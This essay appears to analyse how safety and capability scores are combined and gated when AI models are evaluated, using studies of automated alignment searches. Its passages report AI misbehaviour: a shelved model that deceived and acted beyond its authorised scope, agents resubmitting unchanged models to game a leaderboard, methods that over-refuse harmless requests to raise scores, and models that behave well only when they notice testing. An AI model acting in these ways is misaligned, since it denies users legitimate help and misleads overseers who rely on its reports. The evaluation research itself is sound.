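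The problem is worse for non-inferiority tests. Schultzberg and colleagues calculate that if an unchanged product has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, it passes all ten less than 11% of the time. To restore an overall chance of 80%, they divide the 20% risk of wrongly blocking a good change evenly among the ten guardrails and the target, so each test needs a 98.2% chance of passing. In the example with a three-point margin, that raises the number of items needed per domain from about 2,800 to about 5,800.

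On the other hand, extra non-inferiority gates never make it easier for a harmful model to pass. A model that has lost more than the margin in one domain must still pass that domain's gate, and it has at most a 2.5% chance of doing so, however many other gates there are. Schultzberg (2026), in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, therefore argues that only the target metrics need a stricter significance level. In an experiment with two targets and ten guardrails, a company that allows a 5% error rate should test each target at 2.5%. Counting all twelve metrics would lower this to 0.4%, which would make real improvements harder to detect without adding protection.

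This reasoning applies to a single candidate. Suppose an automated search submits 100 candidates, each with a true loss exactly equal to the margin in one domain. On average, two or three will pass that domain's gate, and if the results are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one will. The search may select one of these because it has a high main score. Retesting the winner on new items removes most of this risk.

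### Gradual erosion

A relative limit also depends on whether the developer resets the baseline after each update. Suppose the developer tolerates a loss of two points and compares each new model with the previous one. Ten updates that each lose one point would all pass, and the model would end up ten points worse. If the developer compared every update with the original model, the third would fail.

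Drug researchers call this *bio-creep*. It occurs when a trial shows that a new drug is not much worse than the current one, the next trial uses the new drug as its reference, and so on. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies the same problem in diagnostic software that its maker keeps updating. The paper scores each version on two domains, sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). A new version is acceptable if it is better in at least one domain and at most five points worse in the other.

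In the first simulation, each update lost 2.5 points in one domain and gained 1.25 in the other, and the losing domain alternated. Each update was an acceptable trade, but the model was 1.25 points worse in both domains after two updates and 6.25 points worse after ten. A policy that compared each version only with the last approved one consistently allowed this decline.

A fixed baseline stops such a decline but protects only the starting level. If a model improves from 80% to 92%, a two-point tolerance against the original still lets it fall back to 78%. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The fixed-baseline policy did about as badly as approving every version, because by then even the poor versions compared well with the original.

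Feng and colleagues propose comparing each new version with every version approved so far. In the example, the model then could not fall below 90%. They test on newly collected patient data each time, so an old score that was high by luck doesn't permanently raise the standard. They also tighten the significance level to allow for the growing number of tests, which makes it harder to approve real improvements. In the simulation with alternating quality, the policy of comparing only with the last version had the highest average performance, partly because its tests were less strict. The stricter policies mainly protect against a long run of small losses, and whether they are worth the delay depends on how likely such a run is.

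### A model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company's researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) says people had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help.

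The losses were in how the model behaved during such tasks. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it reported its own actions honestly.

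OpenAI didn't let the new model's capability gains make up for its losses, which is how a gate should work. An average dominated by capability tests would probably have ranked the new model above the old one. It is less clear whether "the bar" was a fixed level, a comparison with GPT-6 Astra or a judgment by the safety team. If it was a comparison, the same model might have passed if GPT-6 Astra had been more deceptive, a weakness shared by every moving baseline.

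### A model whose developer wanted a lower score

A gate also needs a direction, and the numbers can't supply one. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it had deliberately removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. The released model solved 81% of the tasks. Whether that is a rise or a fall depends on the reference:

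| Reference model | Its score | Change for the released model |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% | −9.5 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% | +47.7 points |

If hacking counts as a capability, a gate with a three-point tolerance rejects the released K3.1 Pro because it scores 9.5 points below the version without the cuts. If hacking counts as a danger, the lower score is an improvement, but a gate that compares each model with its predecessor, K3, rejects both versions of K3.1 Pro because both are far better at hacking.

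Moonshot said it aimed not to extend what freely available models can do, since nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. That amounts to a limit set by the best existing open model. On the scores above, the released version stays under this limit, but the version without the cuts exceeds it. The limit rises whenever any company releases a more capable open model, so a single company that ignores the rule raises it for all the others, even if they each stay just under the current best.

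## Alignment methods optimised against a composite score

An automated search puts more pressure on a scoring rule than a human developer does, because it can try hundreds of methods and keep whichever scores highest. Chen and colleagues published such a search in August 2026, in enough detail to show which trades between domains it found. Their score combines a geometric mean with gates, and they checked the results on tests the searching agents never saw.

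### The search and its score

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a language model from Anthropic. Each run dealt with one of ten alignment failures. These included deception, jailbreaks, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document) and reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants).

Five agents worked on a failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, received its scores and tried again. The agents shared a leaderboard and could build on each other's code. They knew the names of the benchmarks but saw none of the test items, and the rules forbade them to take training data from a stronger model.

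The evaluator scored each method in three steps:

1. On each of three to five safety benchmarks, compute the *headroom closed*, which is (new score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).
2. Take the geometric mean of these fractions. If any benchmark is at or below the baseline, the total is zero.
3. Disqualify the method if the model has become clearly worse on MMLU, on IFEval or on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

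Chen and colleagues also used two tests that did not count towards this score. One was a held-out benchmark for the same failure, which they used to choose among the leading methods. The other was Petri, an auditing tool in which a language model invents scenarios to provoke the failure over several turns and rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. Petri was therefore the only test they did not use to select the method they then audited.

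According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the search closed between 26% and 96% of the headroom, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark.

The agents outscored 28 human safety researchers on all seven failures for which the humans submitted ideas, but the scoring rule may have widened the gap. An idea scores zero if even one benchmark fails to improve, and on three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability gate and scored above zero. The humans had up to eight hours per idea and couldn't revise it after a test, whereas an agent that got a zero could see which benchmark had failed and try again. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

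### Headroom closed in the invented example

| | Honesty | Resistance to flattery | Jailbreak refusal | Harmless requests | Geometric mean, three safety domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.200 | 0.175 | 0.225 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| Method B | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.950 | −4.50 | 0.61 |
| Method C | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | −2.40 | 0.10 |

Over the three safety domains, method B, which over-refuses, scores three times as high as method A. A gate that allows a loss of up to three points on harmless requests rejects B and C, so A ranks first. But if the mean includes harmless requests as a fourth domain, all three methods score zero, and the score can't distinguish A's two-point loss from B's 45-point loss.

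The baseline already handles 90% of harmless requests, so a small drop counts as a large share of the remaining room for improvement. Chen and colleagues included a safety benchmark only if the untrained model scored between 0.05 and 0.9 on it, so only gates could protect domains where the model was already good.

Under this rule, a method gets a positive score only if its measured result improves on every scored benchmark. Above the baseline, a method can still raise its score by trading one benchmark against another. A method that closes 0.5 of the headroom on each of three benchmarks scores 0.50, while one that closes 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 scores 0.55. Dividing by the headroom changes the scores but not the ranking of methods with positive scores, because it scales every method's geometric mean by the same factor.

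An experiment on sycophancy shows how strongly the rule directs a search towards the benchmark with the lowest score. Chen and colleagues restricted some runs to imitating example answers. Among these runs, the best method using only public data closed 41.0% of the headroom on a benchmark about feedback on users' work but 1.5% on one about personal disputes, for a total score of 6.0%. From there, another percentage point on the disputes benchmark would raise the total score about 27 times as much as one on the feedback benchmark. When agents were not restricted to imitation, they reached 67.7% on feedback and 33.3% on disputes, for a total score of 26.4%.

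The suite had three benchmarks, so these totals imply that the score on the remaining benchmark was only about 3.5% in the restricted run and 8% in the unrestricted run. The arithmetic means would be about 15% and 36%. The unrestricted run scores higher under either rule, but the arithmetic mean makes the improvement look much more even than it was.

### What the capability gate let through

All ten reported methods lowered the model's score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions. The methods for prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination each lowered it by 9.5 to 12.0 points. On school maths, the method for reward hacking lowered the score by 10.0 points and the one for social bias lowered it by 5.0. Eight of the ten methods maintained or raised the model's MMLU score.

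All these methods passed the gate, which at 200 to 300 items per test rejects only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues accept that passing rules out a collapse but doesn't certify that capability is unchanged. The losses on IFEval are unlikely to be chance alone. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, all ten would fall about once in a thousand times. The runs share test items and some baselines, however, so they aren't fully independent. A gate applied to each method separately can't take this pattern into account.

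A non-inferiority gate with a three-point margin would have rejected at least the five methods with the largest drops, but it might have left the agents with nothing to submit unless the developers used larger tests. Subtracting a penalty for lost instruction-following from the main score would have given the agents a reason to keep the loss small. To protect general ability, 63% of all proposed methods included something to hold the model near its original behaviour, but the score didn't reward agents for doing more than the gate required.

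### Searching against one benchmark

To test whether several benchmarks were necessary, Chen and colleagues gave one team a single prompt-injection benchmark. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on the suite's other two, which the team hadn't trained against.

The choice of rule matters for such a method. The arithmetic mean of the three results is 20.3%, which looks like a fair success, but the geometric mean is zero because the score on one benchmark fell below the baseline. Neither rule could have revealed the problem if the developers had run only the first benchmark.

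They then repeated the test on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each team optimising a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the headroom on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. On three refusal benchmarks that each team hadn't seen, the winners' average change was within 0.03 of zero. That average is itself a compensatory score, since each winner's score rose on one unseen benchmark and fell on the other two.

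This is good evidence that success on one benchmark may not carry over to others, but it doesn't show how many benchmarks are enough. Chen and colleagues advise using as many as possible, because they found it hard to predict which one would lead to general improvement. But adding benchmarks makes it more likely that one stays flat and makes the whole score zero, as happened when they scored ten failures together.

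### Refusing more as the cheapest gain

The jailbreak teams also had to pass a gate on over-refusal. On HarmBench, methods that failed this gate closed 80.1% of the headroom, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. One model that failed complied with only 6% of harmless requests, well below the required 58%.

B is therefore a realistic example, and if anything a mild one. Adding more benchmarks of harmful requests or using a stricter mean doesn't help, because refusing more improves the scores on all those benchmarks together. In this case, the gate was almost solely responsible for keeping such methods out.

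### How well the score predicted an audit

Chen and colleagues also checked whether a higher score meant safer behaviour in open-ended conversations. For two failures, they ranked all methods that had passed the gate with a positive score, then ran 100 Petri audits on each of four methods from different places in the ranking. Lower audit scores indicate safer behaviour.

| | Deception | Prompt injection |
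|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement came between the bottom and the middle of the leaderboard. On deception, the top-ranked method did no better than the method near the middle. The lowest-ranked deception method was significantly worse than no training, even though its positive score means it had improved every benchmark at least slightly.

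This may be because the benchmarks provide no further useful information once a method does reasonably well on them, or because these small models are close to the safest behaviour they can reach. Safety may also keep improving with the score, but too slowly to detect with four methods per failure. If the returns really are flat, a developer would lose little safety by choosing the method in the upper half that least damages instruction-following.

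The score also failed to predict the audit results when Chen and colleagues made the agents propose more unusual methods. For power seeking, the best-scoring unusual method matched the ordinary winner on the score but was much safer in the audit. For sycophancy, the best-scoring unusual method scored higher than the ordinary winner but did worse in the audit, where it was only slightly better than the untrained model.

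### Luck in a long search

Because test scores vary by chance, a leaderboard that keeps each entrant's best result favours those who submit most often. Taking the geometric mean of gains can magnify the chance variation. Suppose a method closes half the headroom on two benchmarks and none on a third. Its true score is zero, but a chance gain of 0.05 on the third benchmark raises the score to 0.23.

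Resubmitting an unchanged model was the only form of cheating in the study that worked at all. One lucky rerun of an already good method reached the top three on its leaderboard, but no rerun became a reported method. Luck also raises the scores from an honest search. The agents' best score for a failure is the highest of roughly 150 noisy results, which Chen and colleagues say makes it too high.

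### Ten failures in one score

A method that fixes one failure may make another worse, so Chen and colleagues ran two larger searches that scored ten kinds of harmful behaviour together, using Petri ratings instead of benchmarks. Twelve agents worked for a week on GLM-4-32B, and twelve more on Qwen2.5-72B.

The original score no longer worked well, because the untrained models were already close to safe in most of the ten dimensions, and one flat dimension would have produced a zero. The replacement takes the geometric mean only over the dimensions that improve and multiplies it by the share that improve:

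score = (k/10) × (geometric mean of headroom closed in the k improved dimensions)

This avoids the zeros, but it means that a small improvement can lower the score. Suppose a method closes 0.50 of the headroom in nine dimensions and leaves the tenth unchanged. It scores 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45. If the tenth dimension then improves by 0.05, it enters the geometric mean and lowers the score to 0.40. It would have to improve by more than about 0.17 for the score to exceed 0.45. In general, the break-even point is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the geometric mean of the other nine.

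Under this rule, the score therefore rises if the tenth dimension falls from slightly above the baseline to slightly below it, even with no gain anywhere else. A separate gate rejected significant regressions in any dimension, but small ones could pass. The problem seems to have had little effect on the winners, since nine of the ten best accepted submissions for GLM improved all ten dimensions. On harmful uplift (practical help with causing harm), however, the winner closed 9.4% of the headroom, only slightly above its break-even point of about 8.3%.

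Trades between the ten dimensions were common but shallow. Harmful uplift got worse in 135 of the 340 scored submissions for GLM, yet the gate on regressions rejected only two submissions in that run and none in the run for Qwen. The serious trade was again with over-refusal, as a comparison of GLM's accepted winner with its highest-scoring rejected submission shows:

| | Accepted winner | Rejected submission |
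|---|---|---|
| Published score | 21.6% | 48.0% |
| Arithmetic mean of the ten dimensions | 25.5% | 53.2% |
| Lowest dimension | 9.4% | 17.8% |
| Dimensions in which it leads | 1 | 9 |
| Over-refusal rating (1 is best, 10 worst) | 1.047 | 1.871 |

The rejected model would have won under the arithmetic mean, the minimum or pairwise majority. Only the over-refusal gate ruled it out, as in 63 of the 73 rejections for GLM. In the run for Qwen, all twelve rejected submissions that outscored the winner failed the same gate. The four highest-scoring of these had also become worse at school maths.

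Over-refusal couldn't have been an eleventh dimension of the score because the untrained GLM model's rating was already 1.011, almost the best possible. Even the accepted winner's 1.047 would count as closing −327% of the headroom. Both winners passed the gate narrowly, because only the lower ends of their confidence intervals met the limit. Their ratings were above it, so both probably refuse harmless requests slightly more often than before.

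Other gates guarded against less obvious ways a model could look safe. One rejected models whose text had become incoherent, since a judge would find nothing harmful in it. Another rejected models that had become more likely to notice they were being tested, because such a model might behave well only during tests.

### An early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8

Chen and colleagues also applied the joint approach to an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, did the research. It could only write training data, not change the training procedure. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions. The best one used only around 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the safety headroom, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

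That is impressive, but the two figures come from different tasks. Sonnet 5 optimised the model against the audit that produced the 65%, while Anthropic's full training had to deal with many behaviours outside these ten failures. Chen and colleagues say the result doesn't apply directly to overall alignment. The totals also don't show which behaviours account for the remaining difference.

The authors also note that their capability tests cover only maths, college-level knowledge and instruction-following, and that they didn't check whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They confine their claims to failures that someone can measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research consists of tasks that are hard to supervise, where agents could produce convincing results containing errors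 that neither humans nor other agents notice.

*Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post about three case studies at the organisation Arcadia Impact, reports that the metrics agents optimise often don't match the spirit of the task. It also warns that people who read the agents' long logs often form wrong impressions.

### Preference tuning under domain shift

Trades also appear when people compare standard training methods without any automated search. *Preference tuning* trains a model on judgments about which of two answers is better. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tuned Llama-3.1-8B to summarise Reddit posts and then tested it on news articles as well. They compared several tuning methods, including these three:

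- DPO learns directly from the pairs of answers.
- PPO trains a separate reward model on the pairs and uses it to score the model's own new answers.
- GRPO does much the same but judges each answer against others to the same prompt.

The win rate is the percentage of prompts on which an AI judge preferred the model's summary to a human-written one. The mean and minimum in this table are calculated from the published win rates.

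| | Reddit | News | Mean | Lowest | Gap (Reddit − news) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 89.87 | 58.09 | 73.98 | 58.09 | 31.78 |
| GRPO | 62.57 | 58.78 | 60.68 | 58.78 | 3.79 |
| PPO | 44.30 | 59.69 | 52.00 | 44.30 | −15.39 |

Which method ranks first depends on the scoring rule. DPO has the best mean win rate, GRPO the best minimum and PPO the best result on news alone. Karouzos and colleagues put much weight on the gap between Reddit and news, though they didn't merge the win rates into one score, and concluded that methods like DPO transfer poorly. The gap is misleading here. DPO is less than two points behind the others on news, and its gap is large mainly because it is so much better on Reddit. A developer who cares about both kinds of text should probably choose DPO, while one who only needs news summaries has little reason to prefer any of the three.

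The paper's most successful technique used a larger model to write example summaries of news articles. DPO on these examples reached win rates of 95.79% on Reddit and 78.50% on news, better than all three versions above on both. But when the model wrote several summaries of the same article, they were nearly identical. Semantic diversity, a measure of how much their meanings differ, fell to about 0.07. Ordinary training on a mixture of Reddit and news examples kept it at 0.30, with win rates of 61.56% on Reddit and 57.31% on news.

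If diversity counts as a third domain on a scale from 0 to 1, the arithmetic mean still favours the larger model's examples, at 0.60 against 0.50. The geometric mean reverses the order, at 0.37 against 0.47. Neither ranking suits every use, because varied wording matters for creative writing but may not matter to a reader who wants one reliable summary.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) tuned LLaMA-7B and measured how far factuality, safety, conciseness, diversity and proactivity (offering a constructive alternative when refusing) fell on unfamiliar test data. They then averaged these changes. Some scores rose on the unfamiliar data, and those gains offset losses in the average.

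On one group of test sets, PPO had a smaller average fall than DPO when the models wrote with little randomness, 0.062 against 0.079. With more randomness, DPO had the smaller fall, 0.047 against 0.079. A different scoring rule could change the first result. A score based on the worst dimension would make the two methods practically equal, since DPO's largest fall was 0.343 and PPO's was 0.348. Counting falls but not improvements would instead increase PPO's lead. Janiak and colleagues conclude that no method is best in every respect. For example, DPO's long answers made it more proactive but less concise.

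### Learning a skill without the harm that comes with it

Sometimes the training data themselves contain a trade, because the same examples show both a wanted and an unwanted trait. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained models on such examples and tried to make them learn only the wanted trait, which is called *selective generalization*. In one of nine set-ups, the data were reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The wanted trait was answering in French, and the unwanted one was emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad advice in one subject starts to behave harmfully in others.

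Inoculation prompting, an existing method, instructs the model to behave badly during training, so that it is under less pressure to learn the bad behaviour itself, and then removes the instruction. The new method instead adds a small set of weights that already produce the unwanted trait and discards them after training. Two versions also learn when and how strongly to apply these weights.

Riché and colleagues chose which variant of some older methods to report using the wanted trait's score minus the unwanted trait's score. The untrained model scores 0 on both traits. For the wanted trait, 1 is the level reached by training on clean data, and for the unwanted trait, it is the level reached by ordinary training on the mixed data. Scores are capped at 1 and cannot go below 0.

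This difference lets a gain in the wanted trait offset an equal amount of harm, and harm beyond 1 does not lower the score any further. Suppose one variant has 0.9 of the wanted trait and 1.5 of the unwanted one, and another has 0.7 and 0.9. The first scores −0.1 and beats the second, which scores −0.2. Without the cut-off, the first would score −0.6 and lose. Riché and colleagues reason that a developer who gets more harm than from ordinary training can go back to ordinary training. That is sensible when deciding whether to use a method at all, but it is a poor reason to ignore the excess when choosing between two variants.

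The main comparison averaged each trait separately over the nine set-ups and reported a Pareto frontier, the set of methods that no other method beats on both traits. The simplest version of the new method suppressed the unwanted trait most strongly but kept less of the wanted one. The most elaborate version kept about as much of the wanted trait as ordinary training but suppressed the unwanted one less. The choice between them depends on how much of the wanted trait a developer would give up to avoid a given amount of harm. The confidence intervals are wide enough that the order of the leading methods could change.

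The choice of domains affected the ranking too. The weakest method overall was a penalty on any change in the model's answers to unrelated prompts. Riché and colleagues note that such penalties look strong in experiments where the wanted trait is narrow, because preventing all generalization then does no harm. In their own set-ups both traits generalize, so the penalty also limited the wanted trait.

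They also looked for prompts that brought the unwanted trait back after training, even though the prompts didn't ask for it. They found many such prompts for models trained with inoculation prompting. For example, a model trained with an instruction to be evil could turn harmful again when a prompt told it *not* to be evil. They found none for the simplest version of the new method and several for the most elaborate one. If this test is counted as a third domain, the simplest version looks better than it does on the two traits alone.

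## Domains and behaviours the score leaves out

A gate can only protect a domain that someone measures. Every aggregation rule, including the minimum and the arithmetic mean, is a function of the score vector, so two models with the same vector get the same score, however much they differ in what the evaluation doesn't measure.

Leaving out a domain can also make a trade look like an improvement. Suppose the developer in the invented example never tests harmless requests. Method B, which over-refuses, then scores higher than A, C and the baseline in every remaining domain. It therefore ranks first by mean, minimum, mean rank and even Pareto order.

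*FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on financial tasks that require calls to outside tools, and averaged each model's scores on nine metrics. Qwen-3.5-9B came last, with 0.412 overall and only 0.109 for choosing the right tools. But it was the only model with perfect scores on both efficiency metrics, which reward short procedures and avoiding duplicate calls. If the score included only those two metrics, any rule that satisfies weak Pareto would rank it first.

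### When optimising an incomplete list does harm

A domain left out of the score can still improve. All ten methods that Chen and colleagues reported also improved on a benchmark that didn't count towards the score. But *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which omitted domains must get worse.

In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and the person's utility rises with each one. The person gives a machine a *proxy*, an objective that rises with only some of these attributes. All the attributes draw on shared resources, and raising any of them uses more. A state of the world is feasible only if its total resource use stays within a limit and each attribute meets its minimum. The machine raises the proxy as far as the limit allows.

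If this process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there:

1. Suppose an omitted attribute is still above its minimum.
2. Lowering it slightly frees some resources and doesn't affect the proxy.
3. The machine can spend those resources on an attribute in the proxy, so the proxy hadn't reached its maximum.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four attributes can't add up to more than 100. The proxy includes only ad revenue and engagement quality. The table uses invented starting values and a minimum of zero.

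| | Ad revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps at first, because the system starts with too little revenue and engagement. Further optimisation leaves the person worse off than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same eventual loss whichever two attributes the proxy contains.

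The loss here is limited because nothing can fall below zero. In other cases, the loss can be arbitrarily large if two conditions hold. First, moving far enough in any direction must make the world infeasible or undesirable. (Formally, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact.) This typically happens when attributes have diminishing returns relative to the resources they require. Second, some omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough.

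The conclusion can fail in several ways:

- The domains may not compete. Better training data might improve honesty and factual recall together.
- The developer may stop early, as at the middle row of the table.
- The machine may hold every omitted attribute constant. With a suitable proxy, any gain in the proxy is then a gain in utility.
- The person may keep updating the proxy to contain the attributes that currently matter most relative to their cost. This guarantees improvement for a while, provided that the machine moves slowly and doesn't waste resources.

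Training methods that hold a model near its original behaviour roughly match the third case, though Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that protecting a large and unknown set of attributes is difficult. Adding a domain to the score after each newly discovered failure resembles the fourth. This works only if the developer notices the failure before it does much damage.

### The list of domains is itself a weighting

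A domain can also count for too little because of how the developer divides up the others. If the developer splits the jailbreak test into three by type of disguise, and each method's score is the same on all three parts, B's lead over A in arithmetic mean grows from about 0.03 to 0.115 with no change to the models. If the developer instead includes harmless requests twice, A has the highest mean at 0.760, and B's 0.696 is below the baseline's 0.720.

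The minimum stays the same under both changes, apart from the extra noise of smaller tests. If a split reveals that one part really is weaker, the lower minimum is useful information.

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give an example in which a slightly altered copy of one task reverses the whole ranking:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Near-copy of task 3 | Mean of three | Mean of four |
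|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 89 | 93 | 76 | 77 | 86 | 83.75 |
| Model Y | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85 | 84.75 |
| Model Z | 79 | 74 | 99 | 98 | 84 | 87.5 |

Public leaderboards also contain benchmarks that nearly duplicate each other. Sha and Zhao (2026) analysed the six benchmarks of the second Open LLM Leaderboard in *BenchScope*. Two of them, BBH and MMLU-Pro, rank models almost identically (ρ = 0.96), so the average counts much the same ability twice. When Sha and Zhao weighted the six benchmarks at random, the top model changed 38% of the time. The leader under equal weights ranked 441st of 4,576 models on the maths benchmark.

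To measure redundancy across a whole suite, they break the variation between models into independent directions. If σᵢ² is the amount of variation along direction i, then

effective dimensionality = (Σᵢ σᵢ²)² / Σᵢ σᵢ⁴

This number equals 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and K if it is spread evenly over K directions. For the six benchmarks, it is 1.7. Sha and Zhao use it as a screening tool, not as a literal count of abilities.

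*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports a similar result for 54 benchmarks for AI agents. Its procedure started with the benchmark least correlated with the rest, then repeatedly added the most independent one left. After 12 benchmarks, each of the others had a correlation of at least 0.7 with one already chosen. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) also warns that an average gives too much weight to abilities that several benchmarks measure.

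Deleting every redundant benchmark would be risky, however. These correlations describe existing models, and two benchmarks that agree across them may stop agreeing once a developer trains against one. The correlation can also depend on which models are included. Sha and Zhao found a correlation of about +0.5 between a maths and a reasoning benchmark over all 4,576 models, but −0.64 within a selected group of 188. A near-copy may therefore deserve little weight in an average but still be worth keeping as a gate. A low correlation does not always mean that a benchmark measures something different, since very noisy scores also correlate weakly with everything else.

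A model can sometimes reduce a weak domain's weight in a pooled score by flagging fewer items there. Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Multi-domain performance analysis with scores tailored to user preferences*, show that when an evaluator pools results from several domains, each domain's effective weight can depend on the score. For precision, the share of a model's positive answers that are right, the weight depends on how many items the model flags in each domain. Suppose a model flags 90 of 100 comments in one domain with a precision of 0.9, and 10 of 100 in another with a precision of 0.3. The pooled precision is 0.84, because the first domain has nine times the weight of the second.

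### Leaving out logic

*DataFlex-RL* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies ways of choosing and weighting data during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It also compares the effect of reweighting benchmarks with the effect of omitting them. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in nine ways and ran five maths benchmarks, four logic benchmarks and three science benchmarks. Their main score averages the results within each subject, then across the three subjects. The table compares this score with other summaries of the same runs.

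| Summary | Rank correlation with main score | Best minus worst method |
|---|---|---|
| Main score | 1.00 | 3.31 points |
| All 12 benchmarks weighted equally | 0.88 | 2.79 points |
| All test items weighted equally | 0.88 | 2.17 points |
| Five maths benchmarks and one on science | −0.33 | 0.90 points |

Leaving out any single benchmark gave correlations between 0.78 and 0.98. Only the summary without logic produced a very different ranking. One method, which gives extra weight to answers with middling rewards, had the best logic score of the nine methods and the worst science score. The six-benchmark summary ranked this method in the top two, although that summary includes no logic benchmarks and only one of the three science benchmarks.

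Liang and colleagues attribute the change mainly to the missing logic domain, which is plausible, but the small summary also drops two science benchmarks and gives maths five-sixths of the weight. The small summary's ranking may be largely chance, given three runs per method and a spread of only 0.90 points, and a correlation of −0.33 over nine methods isn't clearly different from zero. In their larger experiment, with 12 runs per method on the base version of the model, none of the eight selection and reweighting methods reliably beat uniform sampling. The safest conclusion is that a maths-heavy score did little to predict the broader one.

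### Rules that ignore duplicates

Balduzzi and colleagues propose *Nash averaging*, which ignores exact copies of a task. It treats evaluation as a game:

1. One player chooses a mixture of models and wants a high average score. The other chooses a mixture of tasks and wants a low one.
2. The evaluator finds an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only their own mixture. If there are several, the evaluator takes the one that spreads the weights most evenly.
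3. A model's Nash average is its mean score, weighted by the task player's mixture.

Adding an exact copy of a task changes no model's score, because the two copies share the original's weight. Designers can therefore include every available test without checking for repeats, an advantage that *Deviation Ratings* (2025) also stresses.

In the invented example, the equilibrium puts a weight of 0.84 on resistance to flattery, 0.16 on harmless requests and zero on the other two domains. A and B tie at 0.703, ahead of the baseline at 0.647 and C at 0.643. Including harmless requests twice has no effect. But B's honesty could fall from 0.85 to 0.74 without changing any model's score. A domain with zero weight is effectively left out, even though the developer measured it.

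Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. The weights depend on which models are in the comparison, and the evaluator can't adjust them. A tiny change in the data can also shift them sharply, and in one example it moves half the total weight from one model to another. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) reports a comparison of prompts in which the equilibrium used only two tasks, and the prompt that beat every other under pairwise majority came last.

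The guarantee also covers only exact copies. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) tested a related method by adding up to 1,000 near-copies of prompts chosen to put one model at a disadvantage. The method's ratings changed only gradually, whereas Elo ratings, the system used in chess, became increasingly skewed. This is encouraging for suites with many overlapping tests, but a score that ignores duplicates still can't measure a domain the suite omits.

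### What held-out domains detect

Keeping some tests hidden from whoever optimises the score is a partial check for missing domains. Testing on a held-out domain can show that a method's gains depend on peculiarities of the tests it was optimised on, as happened when Chen and colleagues' agents searched against a single benchmark.

A held-out domain becomes a weaker check when the developer repeatedly uses it to choose a winner. The winner may have done well partly by luck, and retesting it on fresh items mostly corrects for that. But the developer is now also selecting for the held-out domain, so the winner may be good at it and still be bad at the other domains the score leaves out. Fresh items from the same domain can't fix this because they don't test those other domains.

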